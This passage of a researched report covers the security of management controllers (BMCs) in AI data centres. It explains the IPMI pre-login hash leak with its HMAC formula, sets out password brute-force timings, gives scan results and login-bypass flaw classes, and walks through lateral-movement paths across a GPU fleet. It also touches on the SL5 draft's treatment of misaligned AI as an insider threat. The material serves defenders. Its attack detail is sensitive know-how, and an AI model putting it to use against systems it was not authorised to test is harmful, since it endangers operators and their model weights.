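- It checks that the UEFI firmware is set to overwrite the memory.
- It cleans up the InfiniBand network connections between servers.
- It runs measured boot checks if the operator has turned attestation on.
- It checks the server's inventory before anyone else can rent the machine.

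Operators are also supposed to confirm that the firmware versions match the site's standard ones. This check would not have caught Eclypsium's change, which altered a comment but not the version number, and a BMC infected with something like iLOBleed could report a false version. NVIDIA's *Day 0 Day 1 Day 2 Lifecycle* also lists a check of firmware integrity, which would help if something other than the BMC did it. Reinstalling all the firmware is an optional manual step that NVIDIA recommends only where the site's policy requires it. Operators should make that step standard for servers that hold valuable weights.

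According to Oracle's *Secure Compute*, a separate security chip wipes and reinstalls the firmware on every type of server Oracle rents out before each new customer. The chip restarts the server, triggers the installation of known firmware and confirms that it finished. Oracle does not specify whether this includes GPU and network card firmware as well as the BMC's.

Lambda operates the BMC and the DPU itself and gives customers direct access to the rest of the server, including the TPM. It is introducing this first on clusters that it rents to one customer at a time, where servers pass between customers less often. Lambda notes that some customers, including leading AI companies, want direct control of firmware. Giving them that control is hard to combine with locking them out of the components that could endanger the next customer.

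Locking the BMC also makes customers more dependent on the provider. In 2019 Eclypsium advised customers to consider reinstalling the firmware on newly rented servers, but customers can't do this for a BMC they can't reach. The TPM lets them check the host's firmware, but usually not the BMC's. A company planning to put valuable weights on a rented server should therefore ask the provider to reinstall the BMC's firmware before the handover and, if the server has a separate security chip, to supply that chip's signed report on the result.

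## How do attackers get into management controllers, and how many are exposed?

Attackers who can send messages to a management controller (BMC) still have to get past its login. They can guess the password, which a weakness in IPMI makes much easier, or exploit an error in the login code that lets them in without one. In 2026, two separate scans found tens of thousands of BMCs reachable from the public internet.

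### The IPMI login flaw

Version 2.0 of IPMI dates from 2004. In its login, the controller shows that it knows the password before the caller does:

1. The caller asks to open a session, and the controller replies with a session number.
2. The caller sends a username and a random number.
3. The controller replies with its own random number and a check value calculated from that user's password.
4. The caller sends a check value of its own to show that it knows the password too.

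Step 3 lets an administrator's software confirm that it has reached the real controller, but the controller also sends the check value to strangers. The slides by Moore give the formula, here slightly simplified:

check value = HMAC(password, session numbers || random numbers || controller ID || privilege level || username)

The password is the secret key of the HMAC, and the caller already knows all the other inputs. An attacker can therefore compute the HMAC with a guessed password on their own computer and check whether it matches the one in the controller's reply. One reply is enough to test any number of guesses. The attacker never sends the message in step 4, so the guesses don't register as failed logins or trigger an account lockout.

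The security researcher Dan Farmer made this flaw public in 2013, and it became CVE-2013-4786. According to Rapid7's *A Penetration Tester's Guide to IPMI and BMCs* (2013), the specification requires the controller to send the check value, so there is no easy fix other than moving all BMCs to a separate network. Debian's *CVE-2013-4786* describes any correctly implemented device as vulnerable. A manufacturer could leave the value out, but standard IPMI software might then be unable to log in. Dell's advisory calls the problem inherent to the specification and offers no patch, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Newer controllers use a stronger hash function in the formula, but an attacker can still test guesses.

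The formula also requires a BMC to store passwords in a form it can recover, because it needs the actual password to calculate the check value. A website normally keeps only a hash of each password, so a thief who copies its database cannot read the passwords directly. Moore found that Supermicro encrypts stored passwords with the same key across its firmware, while Lenovo uses a separate key for each board and keeps it in a security chip. If a company uses one password for many BMCs, an attacker who breaks into one may be able to read the password for all of them.

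Farmer also found two insecure login options that owners can turn off. Some controllers offer a mode called cipher suite 0, in which a valid username is enough to log in, and some accept an empty username. In 2026 Moore's scan of the public internet found 697 devices that offered cipher suite 0 and 7,614 that accepted an empty username.

### How long does a factory password last?

Supermicro used to ship all its BMCs with the same password. To comply with a California law, it now gives each server its own password, printed on a sticker on the case. The username is still the same on every server, and the password always consists of ten capital letters, so the number of possible passwords is:

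26^10 ≈ 1.4 × 10^14

Lava, an Israeli security company, estimated that eight GPUs could try all of them in about an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). That works out to:

1.4 × 10^14 ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^10 guesses per second

The table shows how long other kinds of random password would last at the same rate. On average, an attacker would find the password in half that time.

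| Password | Possible passwords | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 digits | 1.0 × 10^8 | 0.003 seconds |
| 8 capital letters or digits | 2.8 × 10^12 | 72 seconds |
| 10 capital letters | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1 hour |
| 16 capital letters | 4.4 × 10^22 | 35,000 years |

Each additional letter multiplies the time needed to try every password by 26, so six more letters multiply it by about 309 million. An attacker with 8,000 GPUs would need 35 years to try every 16-letter password. IPMI 2.0 allows passwords of up to 20 characters, so owners can easily protect themselves against this kind of guessing. The letters have to be random, though, because attackers try common words and phrases first.

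HPE's factory passwords have only eight characters. On eight workstation GPUs, Lava tried every combination of capital letters and digits in 32 seconds, faster than the table suggests. Some HPE passwords are even weaker because they contain only digits. Moore found six of these in photographs of 11 factory labels.

Moore also found 694 HPE controllers in use at 84 organizations that still had their factory passwords. All but six were on internal networks. The 694 included 8.6% of the iLO 4 controllers from which he had an administrator's check value, but only one of 4,185 newer iLO 5 controllers and none of 2,342 iLO 6 controllers. Moore had searched only the all-digit password format completely, so the low numbers for newer models do not show that their owners changed the passwords. Of the 694 controllers, 269 ran the last firmware HPE released for iLO 4, so someone had kept their firmware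 up to date without changing the password.

### Lava's scan of the public internet

On May 6, 2026, Lava searched for BMCs using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. It found 36,872 that answered IPMI requests, including more than 14,000 in the United States. Of all those found, 24,650 (67%) sent a check value before login.

Lava said that attackers could recover the passwords behind over 30% of the check values using common wordlists or predictable factory formats. On 6,240 BMCs, an account with an empty username had a weak password. On another 2,340, a named account such as "root" had a password from a public wordlist.

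Lava published these results in late July under a title that began "How We Hacked Thousands of Data Centers in Minutes", according to Mynavi News' *遠隔管理サーバに侵害のリスク、2万台超で認証情報を窃取可能* (2026). The title overstates what the scan found. BTW Media points out that Lava counted internet addresses, so we can't tell from its count how many data centres or companies are behind them. Finding a matching password is also only a step towards a break-in. Some of the addresses may have been decoys, which Moore found to be common.

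The most relevant result for AI companies comes from two servers at neighbouring addresses at a US company that rents out whole GPU servers and whose published policy allows outsiders to test its systems. Both had current Supermicro boards. Lava recovered both factory passwords but did not log in. It told the company the same day, and the company closed the exposure. Two servers can't show how common the problem is among GPU rental companies, but they show that buying recent hardware does not prevent it.

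Lava warns that a stolen login often works on several management interfaces at the same site, according to Techzine. Supermicro's factory passwords differ from server to server, so an attacker has to crack each one separately. An operator who replaces them should still give each BMC its own long random password.

Lava contacted Supermicro in June. Supermicro agreed that the attack was plausible with current GPUs and repeated its advice to change the factory password during setup. It said it would consider longer passwords or a wider range of characters for future hardware. Owners of existing servers have to change the passwords themselves.

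Companies often put BMCs on the internet by accident. On many servers, the host and the BMC share a network port. In Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, Moore explains that if the BMC's settings reset, it may request an address on whatever network that port is connected to. The firewall rules for that network are usually meant for the server, and the administrator may not know that the BMC uses the same port.

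### Moore's study of 40 vendors' firmware

Moore, a co-founder of runZero, helped write the first public tools for testing IPMI in 2013. In August 2026 he presented a much larger study at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences. He collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors of BMCs and similar devices, such as remotely controlled power units, and used language models to look for flaws in the firmware.

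Moore first unpacked the firmware and converted its machine code into a form closer to source code. The models then searched this code for possible flaws and tried to disprove each one. Any possible flaw they couldn't disprove was then tested on emulated firmware or on one of nine physical servers.

Between July 1 and August 2, the work used 38 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The models generated 161 million of these. Most of the rest was earlier text that they processed again, according to the slides for Moore's DEF CON talk. Half of the tokens were used to measure how many devices were vulnerable, and 6% were used to develop exploits.

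Moore compared eight models on the same part of HPE's iLO 4 firmware, in which he was tracking 12 issues. All eight models found six of the issues, but two issues were each found by only one model. Moore recommends running several models on the same code and using their agreement to filter out mistakes, but a strict version of this rule would have discarded those two issues.

Much of the effort went into separating real flaws from false reports, as it did with Mjolnir, the AI system that audited open chip designs. Moore's slides describe five findings that turned out to be wrong. Three had already become draft security advisories, and Moore had sent two to a vendor, with caveats.

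In the end, Moore confirmed 123 findings across 31 vendors. He rated nine as critical, 14 as high and the rest as medium, low or informational. He also drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. Most of the flaws require a valid login, but he found four ways to become an administrator without one, spread across the firmware of three vendors. The login flaws were mainly of four kinds:

- **Steps out of order.** Some controllers accept the last step of a login without the earlier ones, and then check it against empty or leftover values in memory.
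- **Built-in secrets.** Supermicro had added a fixed password to its firmware to stop the leak of check values, but attackers could use it to bypass the login.
- **Missing encryption checks.** Three vendors' controllers agree with the caller to encrypt a session but then accept unencrypted commands in it. An attacker may be able to slip commands into an administrator's session.
- **Mixed-up sessions.** Some controllers let a caller reassign an open session, which can turn an ordinary user into an administrator.

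The OpenBMC flaws, which todb disclosed for runZero on September 15, 2026, may affect the most products because many manufacturers build on OpenBMC's code. Network World lists Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs, and machines at Intel and Google as using it. One flaw could let an attacker make OpenBMC check a login against a default key instead of the user's password, and anyone can read that key in OpenBMC's source code. Google's researchers found another severe flaw in the same login code in 2021. Manufacturers modify OpenBMC, so an operator has to check whether each product is affected and whether its manufacturer has released a fix.

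### How many controllers open without a password?

Moore scanned devices on the public internet and compared them with an anonymized sample from the internal networks of runZero's customers. The table shows how many he considered open to an attacker with no login, first counting only the flaws already known and then adding the ones he found.

| | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
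| Devices in the count | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open when Moore's findings are included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Sent a check value before login | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The last row is a separate measure, because an attacker with a check value still has to guess the password.

The percentages are shares of all the devices in each count. On the public internet, only about two thirds of the devices were BMCs, and about 22% were decoys that researchers set up to attract and study attackers. Moore's scanner skipped the decoys it recognized, but he left them in the total, so the public percentages are too low. Without the decoys, the share of open public devices would be about 2.5% before his findings and 29% after, almost the same as on internal networks.

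Moore attributes the lower public rates to survivor bias. Attackers quickly find weak devices on the internet, so presumably many owners have already had to fix or disconnect them. Owners had no such reason to act on flaws that were still secret, which may explain why the public and internal shares are so close once those flaws are included.

Moore's DEF CON slides give different figures, with an increase from 8% to 21% on the public internet and from 12% to 30% on internal networks. These figures also count default and weak passwords, which explains the higher starting points. But a broader definition should not lower the final figure for the public internet, so the underlying data probably differ too. Press reports also vary, with TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* giving totals of 86,000 public and 120,000 internal devices. Overall,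 Moore's findings suggest that between a fifth and a third of the devices were open to attackers who had not cracked a password.

The number of public devices that leak check values is more certain. Moore's slides give 24,129 in one place and 23,288 in another, both close to Lava's 24,650. The two scans were not fully independent because both used Shodan.

Fewer BMCs may be on the internet now than in 2013. That year, one academic census counted about 100,000, and Moore had found around 300,000 servers at serious risk, according to Dark Reading's *New Gaping Security Holes Found Exposing Servers*. The counts used different methods, so the size of any decline is uncertain.

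For a large AI company, the internal figures matter more, because its BMCs are usually on a private network. An attacker has to get onto that network first, but may then find BMCs that are easy to break into. The sample comes from runZero's customers and does not show how AI data centres compare.

### CVE-2024-54085: skipping the login in Redfish

Redfish doesn't leak password hashes as IPMI does, but it has had login flaws of its own. Moore's public scan found Redfish responding on 84,765 devices, about twice as many as IPMI.

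The best-known of these flaws, CVE-2024-54085 in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, received a severity score of 10 out of 10. Every web request includes headers, which are short lines of information that the sender writes. MegaRAC used one of these headers to determine whether a request needed a login, so an attacker could bypass the login by writing a false value.

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed the flaw in March 2025. The research built on Eclypsium's July 2023 report of another MegaRAC login bypass that used a false header, and fixing that bypass evidently did not remove other flaws like it.

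Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo, according to SecurityWeek. AMI released patches, but *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* reported in June 2025 that only some manufacturers had released them for their own products. It also named NVIDIA and Supermicro among known users of this line of AMI firmware, but that alone does not show their products were vulnerable.

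On June 25, 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA did not name the attackers or their victims. Eclypsium named five hacking groups as possible culprits because they had previously attacked firmware or kept long-term access to important targets, but that history is only grounds for suspicion.

The same kind of mistake appears in other vendors' products. In 2026 Cisco disclosed a flaw in its management controller, CVE-2026-20093, that let someone without a login change any user's password, including an administrator's. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* gives the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

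### Confirmed attacks

Criminals were attacking BMCs before CISA's list began in 2021. In 2018 the group behind the JungleSec ransomware broke into Linux servers through IPMI and encrypted their files. Moore describes CVE-2017-12542, a login bypass in HPE's iLO 4, as the most exploited flaw in HPE's controllers. The iLOBleed malware also ran on iLO 4.

During its 2026 scan, Lava found a ransom note on the login page of an iLO 4 controller. The note said the server's data had been encrypted and demanded 0.3 bitcoin. Someone had clearly gained enough access to edit the page, but nobody has confirmed that they encrypted anything. Criminals left similar notes on iLO 4 controllers in 2018, so this one may be several years old.

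The note also doesn't show that the attacker used the IPMI login flaw, since iLO 4 has had other flaws. In October 2026 CISA rated exploitation of the IPMI flaw, CVE-2013-4786, as "none", according to GCVE (2013). That rating is weak evidence that attackers ignore the flaw, because CISA's scale reserves "none" for flaws with no public exploit code, and this one has had such code since 2013. An attacker who uses the flaw to guess a password also logs in like an ordinary administrator, so an investigator may never learn how they got the password.

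None of the known cases involves stolen model weights. Lava's two GPU servers and Moore's tests on physical machines show what an attacker could do. No confirmed attack using Moore's new flaws seems to have become public by early December 2026.

Attackers may soon be able to exploit the flaws described in runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*. The company said it would publish the technical details of each flaw only when its disclosure process ended. But in August it released OOBscan, a free tool that finds vulnerable BMCs and can run some of the login bypasses automatically. Operators can use it to check their own networks, and an intruder already inside a network can use it too.

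## How should the management network be separated from model serving?

Model servers have to accept input from strangers, and they run large programs that change often, such as the serving software and the GPU driver. Operators should therefore expect an attacker to take over a serving process eventually. The management network carries commands that can restart or reinstall every server in the cluster, so an attacker who can reach it from a serving process can compromise the other servers too.

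In *Mind the Gap*, Moore (2026) treats network access to a baseboard management controller (BMC) as equivalent to physical access to the server. Users never need to contact a BMC, so an operator can block almost all traffic between the management and model-serving networks without affecting the service.

### Ways to separate the networks

Operators can combine several methods.

| Method | What it stops | What gets past it |
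|---|---|---|
| Separate switches and cables | Traffic from the serving network, even if someone misconfigures a switch | Attacks by one BMC on another |
| Virtual network on shared switches | Traffic from the serving network, if every switch has the right settings | Configuration mistakes, a compromised switch |
| Dedicated BMC port | BMCs appearing on the serving network by accident | Someone changing the port setting |
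| Access list or firewall | Connections from unapproved addresses | Traffic that never crosses the firewall |
| Jump host with strong login | Direct use of a stolen BMC password | Takeover of the jump host |
| One segment per BMC | Attacks by one BMC on another | Attacks through the management servers |

NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) rates physically separate equipment as the most secure option, but an expensive one, because it needs extra switches, cables and servers. The cheaper alternative is a virtual local area network (VLAN), in which switches label each packet with a network number and deliver it only to ports on that network. Management and user traffic can then share cables without mixing, but a mistake in one switch's settings can let them mix. The NSA recommends encrypting management traffic because it may leak onto the user network. Moore notes that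 accidental overlaps between VLANs can last for years.

A machine connected to both networks can undo even physical separation. Moore describes a server that got a second network connection for a migration and kept it after the project ended. Linux does not normally forward packets between networks, but installing container software such as Docker turns forwarding on without creating a log entry. In Moore's example, Docker does not open a route by itself because a firewall rule still drops forwarded packets by default, but that rule is then the only thing keeping the two networks apart.

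If a BMC shares a network port with the host, the switch applies the host's rules to the BMC too. A dedicated port avoids this, but on many servers the choice of port is a setting. According to Moore's *Lights Out* slides, a BMC administrator on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco servers can change it with an IPMI command, and on Huawei servers a less privileged account can too. An attacker with that access might be able to move a BMC onto the serving network.

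A jump host is a well-protected computer that administrators must log in to before they can contact any BMC. IPMI logins use only a password, so the jump host is a good place to require a second factor, such as a hardware key. It also gives the operator one place to record who did what. The NSA recommends at least two dedicated management machines in case one fails.

Two BMCs on the same VLAN can contact each other directly through the switch, bypassing the firewall. To prevent this, an operator can give each BMC its own VLAN. Many switches also offer port isolation, which lets each BMC contact the management servers but not other BMCs.

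### One compromised server out of 1,000

Suppose a company serves a model from 1,000 identical servers, each with one BMC. An attacker exploits a flaw in the serving software to take over the serving process on one server. The process does not have root. The table shows how far the attacker can get under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the attacker still needs | Other BMCs they can then contact |
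|---|---|---|
| Flat network | Nothing | 999 |
| Separate networks | Root on the host, then control of its BMC | 999 |
| Separate networks, in-band channel disabled | Root, plus a flaw in another link between the host and its BMC | 999 |
| The same, with one segment per BMC | All of the above, plus a way through the management servers | None directly |

On a **flat network**, the servers and BMCs can all contact each other. The attacker can use the compromised process to guess passwords or exploit a login flaw on the other 999 BMCs. If these BMCs were like the internal devices that runZero sampled, about 290 of them would let the attacker in without a password. But the servers are identical and probably run the same firmware, so a flaw that opens one BMC is likely to open all of them. The same applies if they share a password.

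With separate networks, the firewall blocks those login requests, so the attacker needs root, perhaps through a flaw in the GPU driver. With root, they can send commands to the server's own BMC over the in-band channel, which on many servers requires no password. That BMC is on the same management network as the other 999. From there, the attacker can try to log in to the other BMCs and use each one to take over its host.

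The firewall does not stop this attack because no packet crosses it. The commands to the first BMC travel inside the server, and the BMCs contact each other within their own network. A firewall between serving and management is therefore not enough if the host can command its own BMC.

Moore argues that only the initial break-in requires a vulnerability, since the remaining steps use documented features and a reused password. This is true for some BMCs but probably too pessimistic for others. An administrator account lets an attacker give a BMC commands, but to attack its neighbours they have to run their own software on it. Some BMCs allow this by giving administrators a Linux command line or accepting unsigned firmware. On the rest, the attacker needs another flaw. Moore's *Lights Out* slides list several, including one that gives a BMC administrator root access to the BMC.

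If the operator disables the in-band channel, an attacker with root on the host no longer has an easy way into the BMC. The operator has to do this in the BMC's own settings. Moore also suggests preventing Linux from loading the channel's drivers, but an attacker with root can usually load them again. Signature checks do not help, because these drivers normally come with the kernel and have valid signatures.

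Other links may also need closing. HPE's BMCs have their own channel to the host, and many servers contain a small internal network between the host and the BMC. Some BMCs trust requests that arrive over this network, and the AMI login bypass that CISA listed as exploited in 2025 made a remote request look like one of these. Hardware flaws such as Pantsdown may also remain, and an attacker who finds one can again reach all 999 other BMCs.

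**One segment per BMC.** On a shared network, the number of pairs of BMCs that can contact each other is:

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

Putting each BMC in its own segment removes the connections between BMCs and leaves only the 1,000 connections to the management servers. An attacker who controls one BMC then has to attack those servers or wait for one of them to log in. The compromised BMC could capture the password at login, but that password would be of little use elsewhere if every BMC had a different one.

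Separating the management network prevents an attacker from using BMCs to survive a reinstall or damage hardware across the fleet, but it does not stop an attacker from spreading through the cluster by other routes. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security*, warn that root on one computing node may be equivalent to root on all of them, depending on how the cluster is configured.

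### What the official guidance asks for

US government guidance generally recommends that only administrators reach the management network, and that they enter it through a controlled point. It gives less attention to isolating BMCs from each other.

NIST SP 800-223, a 2024 guide by Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, divides a supercomputer into four zones. According to the guide, administrators might enter the management zone through a jump host or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection with its own login. Networks in the management zone should not have routes outside the cluster. The guide "highly" recommends several physical networks, partly because administrators can use one to diagnose a failure in another.

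The management zone contains the job scheduler as well as the BMCs, so following the zones does not automatically isolate the BMCs. The scheduler takes requests from ordinary users, and SP 800-223 warns that an attacker who compromises such a service may gain more privileges. An AI company should therefore keep its scheduler off the network that reaches the BMCs.

NIST published the final version of a companion document, SP 800-234, in May 2026. In it, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapt 60 of NIST's standard security controls to high-performance computing, including systems that train AI models. The public draft, Guo, Licata and colleagues' *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2025), included these controls for the management zone:

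- **AC-2 and AC-3:** Only system administrators may enter, and access to one zone may not automatically give access to another.
- **AC-17(4):** Administrators use an approved entry point, such as a jump host, and their path does not overlap with the paths users take. Separate networks or VLANs can achieve this.
- **IA-2(1):** Logging in to the cluster requires a second factor, and so does switching to another identity. Each organization decides whether to ask for it again between zones.
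- **IA-11:** Administrators have to log in again at normal intervals, although users elsewhere in the cluster may keep long sessions.
- **AU-2 and AU-3:** The management zone has the highest priority for detailed logs.

The choice in IA-2(1) might let an attacker who hijacks an administrator's session in the access zone continue into the management zone without a second check, if the account already has management rights. A company with valuable model weights should ask for the second factor again.

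The draft also accepts that encrypting traffic inside a supercomputer may be impractical, and suggests using private networks instead. That exception makes sense for GPUs exchanging hundreds of gigabits per second, but there is little reason to apply it to BMC commands, which are tiny. In 2020, the NSA advised encrypting all management traffic.

In 2023, NSA and CISA jointly recommended protecting BMCs with strong credentials, regular updates, monitoring for firmware changes, and a separate VLAN that only administrators' machines can reach, as iTnews reported in *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*. SoftIron, which sells its own BMC, reproduces the agencies' advice to scan BMC firmware periodically and to protect unused BMCs, because someone may activate them one day. This advice is sensible, but a single VLAN for every BMC would still let an attacker reach the whole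 fleet, as in the second arrangement in the example.

CISA's *BOD 23-02*, a directive from June 2023, is compulsory but has a narrower purpose. When a federal civilian agency learns that a management interface, such as an HPE or Dell BMC, is reachable from the public internet, it has 14 days to remove the interface from the internet or put it behind a separate system that checks each connection. The directive also covers systems that other companies host for these agencies.

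CISA prefers the second option because, according to its implementation guidance, a check outside the BMC still works if the BMC has a flaw. One acceptable design puts management interfaces in small segments behind a system that performs this check, which is close to Moore's one segment per device. But an agency can also comply by making its BMCs reachable only from its internal network. If its GPU servers are on that network, they can still contact every BMC, as in the first arrangement.

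### NVIDIA's cluster designs

NVIDIA's security researchers advise operators to put BMCs on isolated networks and never expose them to the internet. NVIDIA's cluster designs separate the networks, but they leave some connections for the operator to control.

In the B300 SuperPOD, the BMCs have their own switches, and their traffic shares only the central switches with user traffic. NVIDIA also has the cluster announce routes for its in-band and out-of-band networks to the customer's network. With these routes, the customer's network can deliver packets to the BMCs, although the routes don't let anyone log in. The customer needs a firewall between its network and the cluster to stop office laptops from contacting the BMCs.

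NVIDIA's *Networking* guide for BasePOD, a design for smaller clusters of H100 and H200 servers, requires a route between the BMC network and the in-band network. The cluster manager, the software that installs and controls the servers, needs this route to send commands to the BMCs. An access list should restrict the route to the machines that run the cluster manager, because otherwise any server on the in-band network might be able to use it. In NVIDIA's *BCM Networking Setup* for the newer GB200 and GB300 racks, the cluster manager also connects to both the installation networks and the BMC network.

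The cluster manager is therefore the main remaining weak point in the 1,000-server example. It can command every BMC, even if each has its own network segment. Servers also contact it over the in-band network to get their software and settings, so an attacker on one server may be able to attack it.

An operator could reduce this risk by moving BMC commands to a small separate program on its own machine. The program would accept only a few kinds of request from the cluster manager and limit how many servers it restarts or updates each hour. With a limit of 20, an attacker would need 50 hours to reach all 1,000 servers, which would give staff time to notice. Larger maintenance jobs could require approval from a second person.

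Some designs separate the networks further. Cisco's design for GB300 racks has one network for traffic between GPUs, one for storage and in-band management, and one for out-of-band management.

DPUs can enforce separation from inside the server. In NVIDIA's B300 design, user and in-band traffic passes through the DPUs, so they can block packets addressed to the management network even if an attacker has root on the host. This resembles CISA's idea of a check outside the device. The blocking works only if the operator locks the DPU so that the host cannot change its settings.

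A DPU cannot block the in-band channel between the host and its BMC, because that traffic never reaches a network card. DPUs also add devices that need protection. A B300 server has two DPUs, each with its own BMC on the management network. Including the host's BMC, that makes three per server and 1,728 in a full SuperPOD of 576 servers.

Operators who give each BMC its own VLAN can have at most 4,094 on one network, because an ordinary VLAN number has 12 bits and two of the 4,096 values are reserved. A cluster of 1,000 B300 servers would need 3,000 VLANs. Port isolation avoids the limit, as does VXLAN, the kind of virtual network in NVIDIA's design, which has about 16 million numbers.

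### Costs and objections

Strict separation can lock administrators out when they most need access. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres. The company's out-of-band network failed too, so engineers had to go to the data centres, and the outage lasted about six hours. A management network is more useful in an emergency if it does not depend on the production network's switches or login service. This favours physical separation, because a failure in shared central switches could disable both networks.

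The NSA warns that if both networks use the same login or logging service, an attacker can use it to cross from one to the other. A separate login service costs more to run, and operators need an emergency account in case it fails. Some sites keep a mobile data connection as a backup route, but Moore points out that attackers can also use it to get in, and that the firewall's rules may not cover it.

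The NSA suggests connecting critical devices, such as the firewalls at the edge of a network, through console switches. These give administrators a simple text connection to each device without putting the devices on a common network, so a compromised device cannot attack the others. But Moore warns that a single login to such a switch can give access to every device in a cabinet. Operators should protect these switches as carefully as the jump host.

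Monitoring tools often need data from both networks. For example, an engineer diagnosing a slow GPU may want to compare its workload with temperature and power readings from the BMC. An operator can place a collector on the management network to gather these readings and send them to the monitoring system, and block all connections in the other direction so that the monitoring system cannot contact a BMC.

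Disabling the in-band channel can also break host tools that read sensors or update firmware. Some BMCs let operators restrict the channel instead. OpenBMC can filter it to accept only approved commands, although the operator has to turn filtering on, and Lenovo lets owners choose how much privilege the channel gives. An operator could keep the sensor readings and block commands that create accounts or replace firmware.

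Physical separation may cost less than it seems. The BMCs of 1,000 B300 servers would fill 63 48-port switches, but NVIDIA's design already gives BMCs their own switches at this level. Full separation mainly requires extra central switches to connect them, which should cost very little compared with 1,000 AI servers. Finding people to design the network and keep its rules correct is harder, especially for smaller companies that rent out GPUs.

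For those companies, the order of work matters. Moore's *Lights Out* slides recommend roughly the following:

1. Turn off IPMI where the server allows it, use only Redfish, and restrict which addresses can reach Redfish.
2. Disable the in-band channel.
3. Give every BMC a different username as well as a different password. An attacker then has to find a valid username before the BMC will send a check value for its password.
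4. Put each BMC in its own VLAN where possible.
5. Use the dedicated port instead of sharing one with the host.

Even a small company can do the first three with little or no new equipment. A large AI company should probably give the fourth higher priority. Its servers are nearly identical, so one unknown flaw could let an attacker into every BMC, and separate network segments would still limit the damage.

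Some engineers object to dedicated management hardware. In December 2025 a developer of Cisco's firewalls wrote on the NANOG mailing list for network operators that security customers of all sizes dislike separate management ports with their own operating system. An extra operating system needs updates and may contain flaws, as those on BMCs have. Another participant expected any change to take a full replacement cycle, because new equipment has to share the old management network until every old device is gone. Buyers of AI servers have less choice, since the servers come with BMCs.

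Separation can also lead operators to postpone BMC updates because they assume no attacker can reach the BMCs. This may help explain why runZero found more devices vulnerable through known flaws on internal networks than on the internet. runZero warns that the flaws it found in 2026 may let attackers bypass network separation. Once an attacker has reached one BMC, the others may have only their own firmware to protect them.

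Operators should also test the separation, because network diagrams show the intended design, which according to Moore almost never matches the actual network. An operator can try to contact every BMC address from a serving machine, and any reply means a route exists. Moore's free tool runZeroHound looks for less obvious connections, such as the same login key appearing on two networks, which may mean that one machine is connected to both. But Moore says the tool cannot detect whether the BMCs can contact each other. Testing that requires connecting a computer to a BMC's switch port and trying to reach the other BMCs.

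## What do the strictest standards ask, and how close are AI companies?

AI companies and researchers often measure security on a scale from RAND, a US research organization. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should withstand. RAND based the levels on 38 ways to steal weights and on interviews with 32 experts. The levels cover only theft, so a company that meets one could still be vulnerable to sabotage.

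### RAND's five levels

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the main ones that concern hardware and firmware.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Hardware and firmware measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Recent devices with a root of trust, such as a TPM |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Security updates, including firmware, within 21 days on production systems |
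| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Critical updates within 7 days, separate machines for weights, vetted hardware suppliers |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Source-code audits of hardware, confidential computing, physical limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation of weights, formal verification of key hardware, very few approved suppliers |

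Up to RAND's SL3, a company can mostly buy ordinary hardware from reputable suppliers and keep it updated. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It wants the source code of all hardware audited, and says network cards and GPUs are a particularly large gap. An AI company cannot close that gap alone, because NVIDIA does not publish its GPU firmware.

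RAND also assumes that some defences will fail, so it asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if an attacker defeats all the others. A server's verified boot, disk encryption and attestation would not count as three independent layers if they all depended on one security chip.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about attackers whose methods are mostly secret. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

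### The SL5 draft standard

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues began turning RAND's top level into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that the Institute for Security and Technology lists among its programmes (IST, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). About 100 specialists contributed, including security engineers from leading AI companies. The acknowledgements name staff of Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they do not necessarily endorse every requirement.

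The draft assumes an attacker comparable to a team of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The team can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and can use access that its state has built up over decades. The draft is mainly for companies whose models are close to automating AI research, because a rival state would have strong reasons to steal such a model or sabotage the work. Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned AI models as an insider threat, but leave specific measures against them to later versions.

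The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. It supplements SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

### What the draft asks of accelerators

An accelerator that meets the draft's requirements protects the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. The next table compares NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs against the main requirements, using the draft's assessment and details from earlier sections.

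| Requirement | Blackwell |
|---|---|
| A root of trust with a built-in identity key that the host cannot read | Yes |
| Only firmware signed by the manufacturer | Yes |
| Stored boot measurements for attestation | Yes |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes, in confidential mode |
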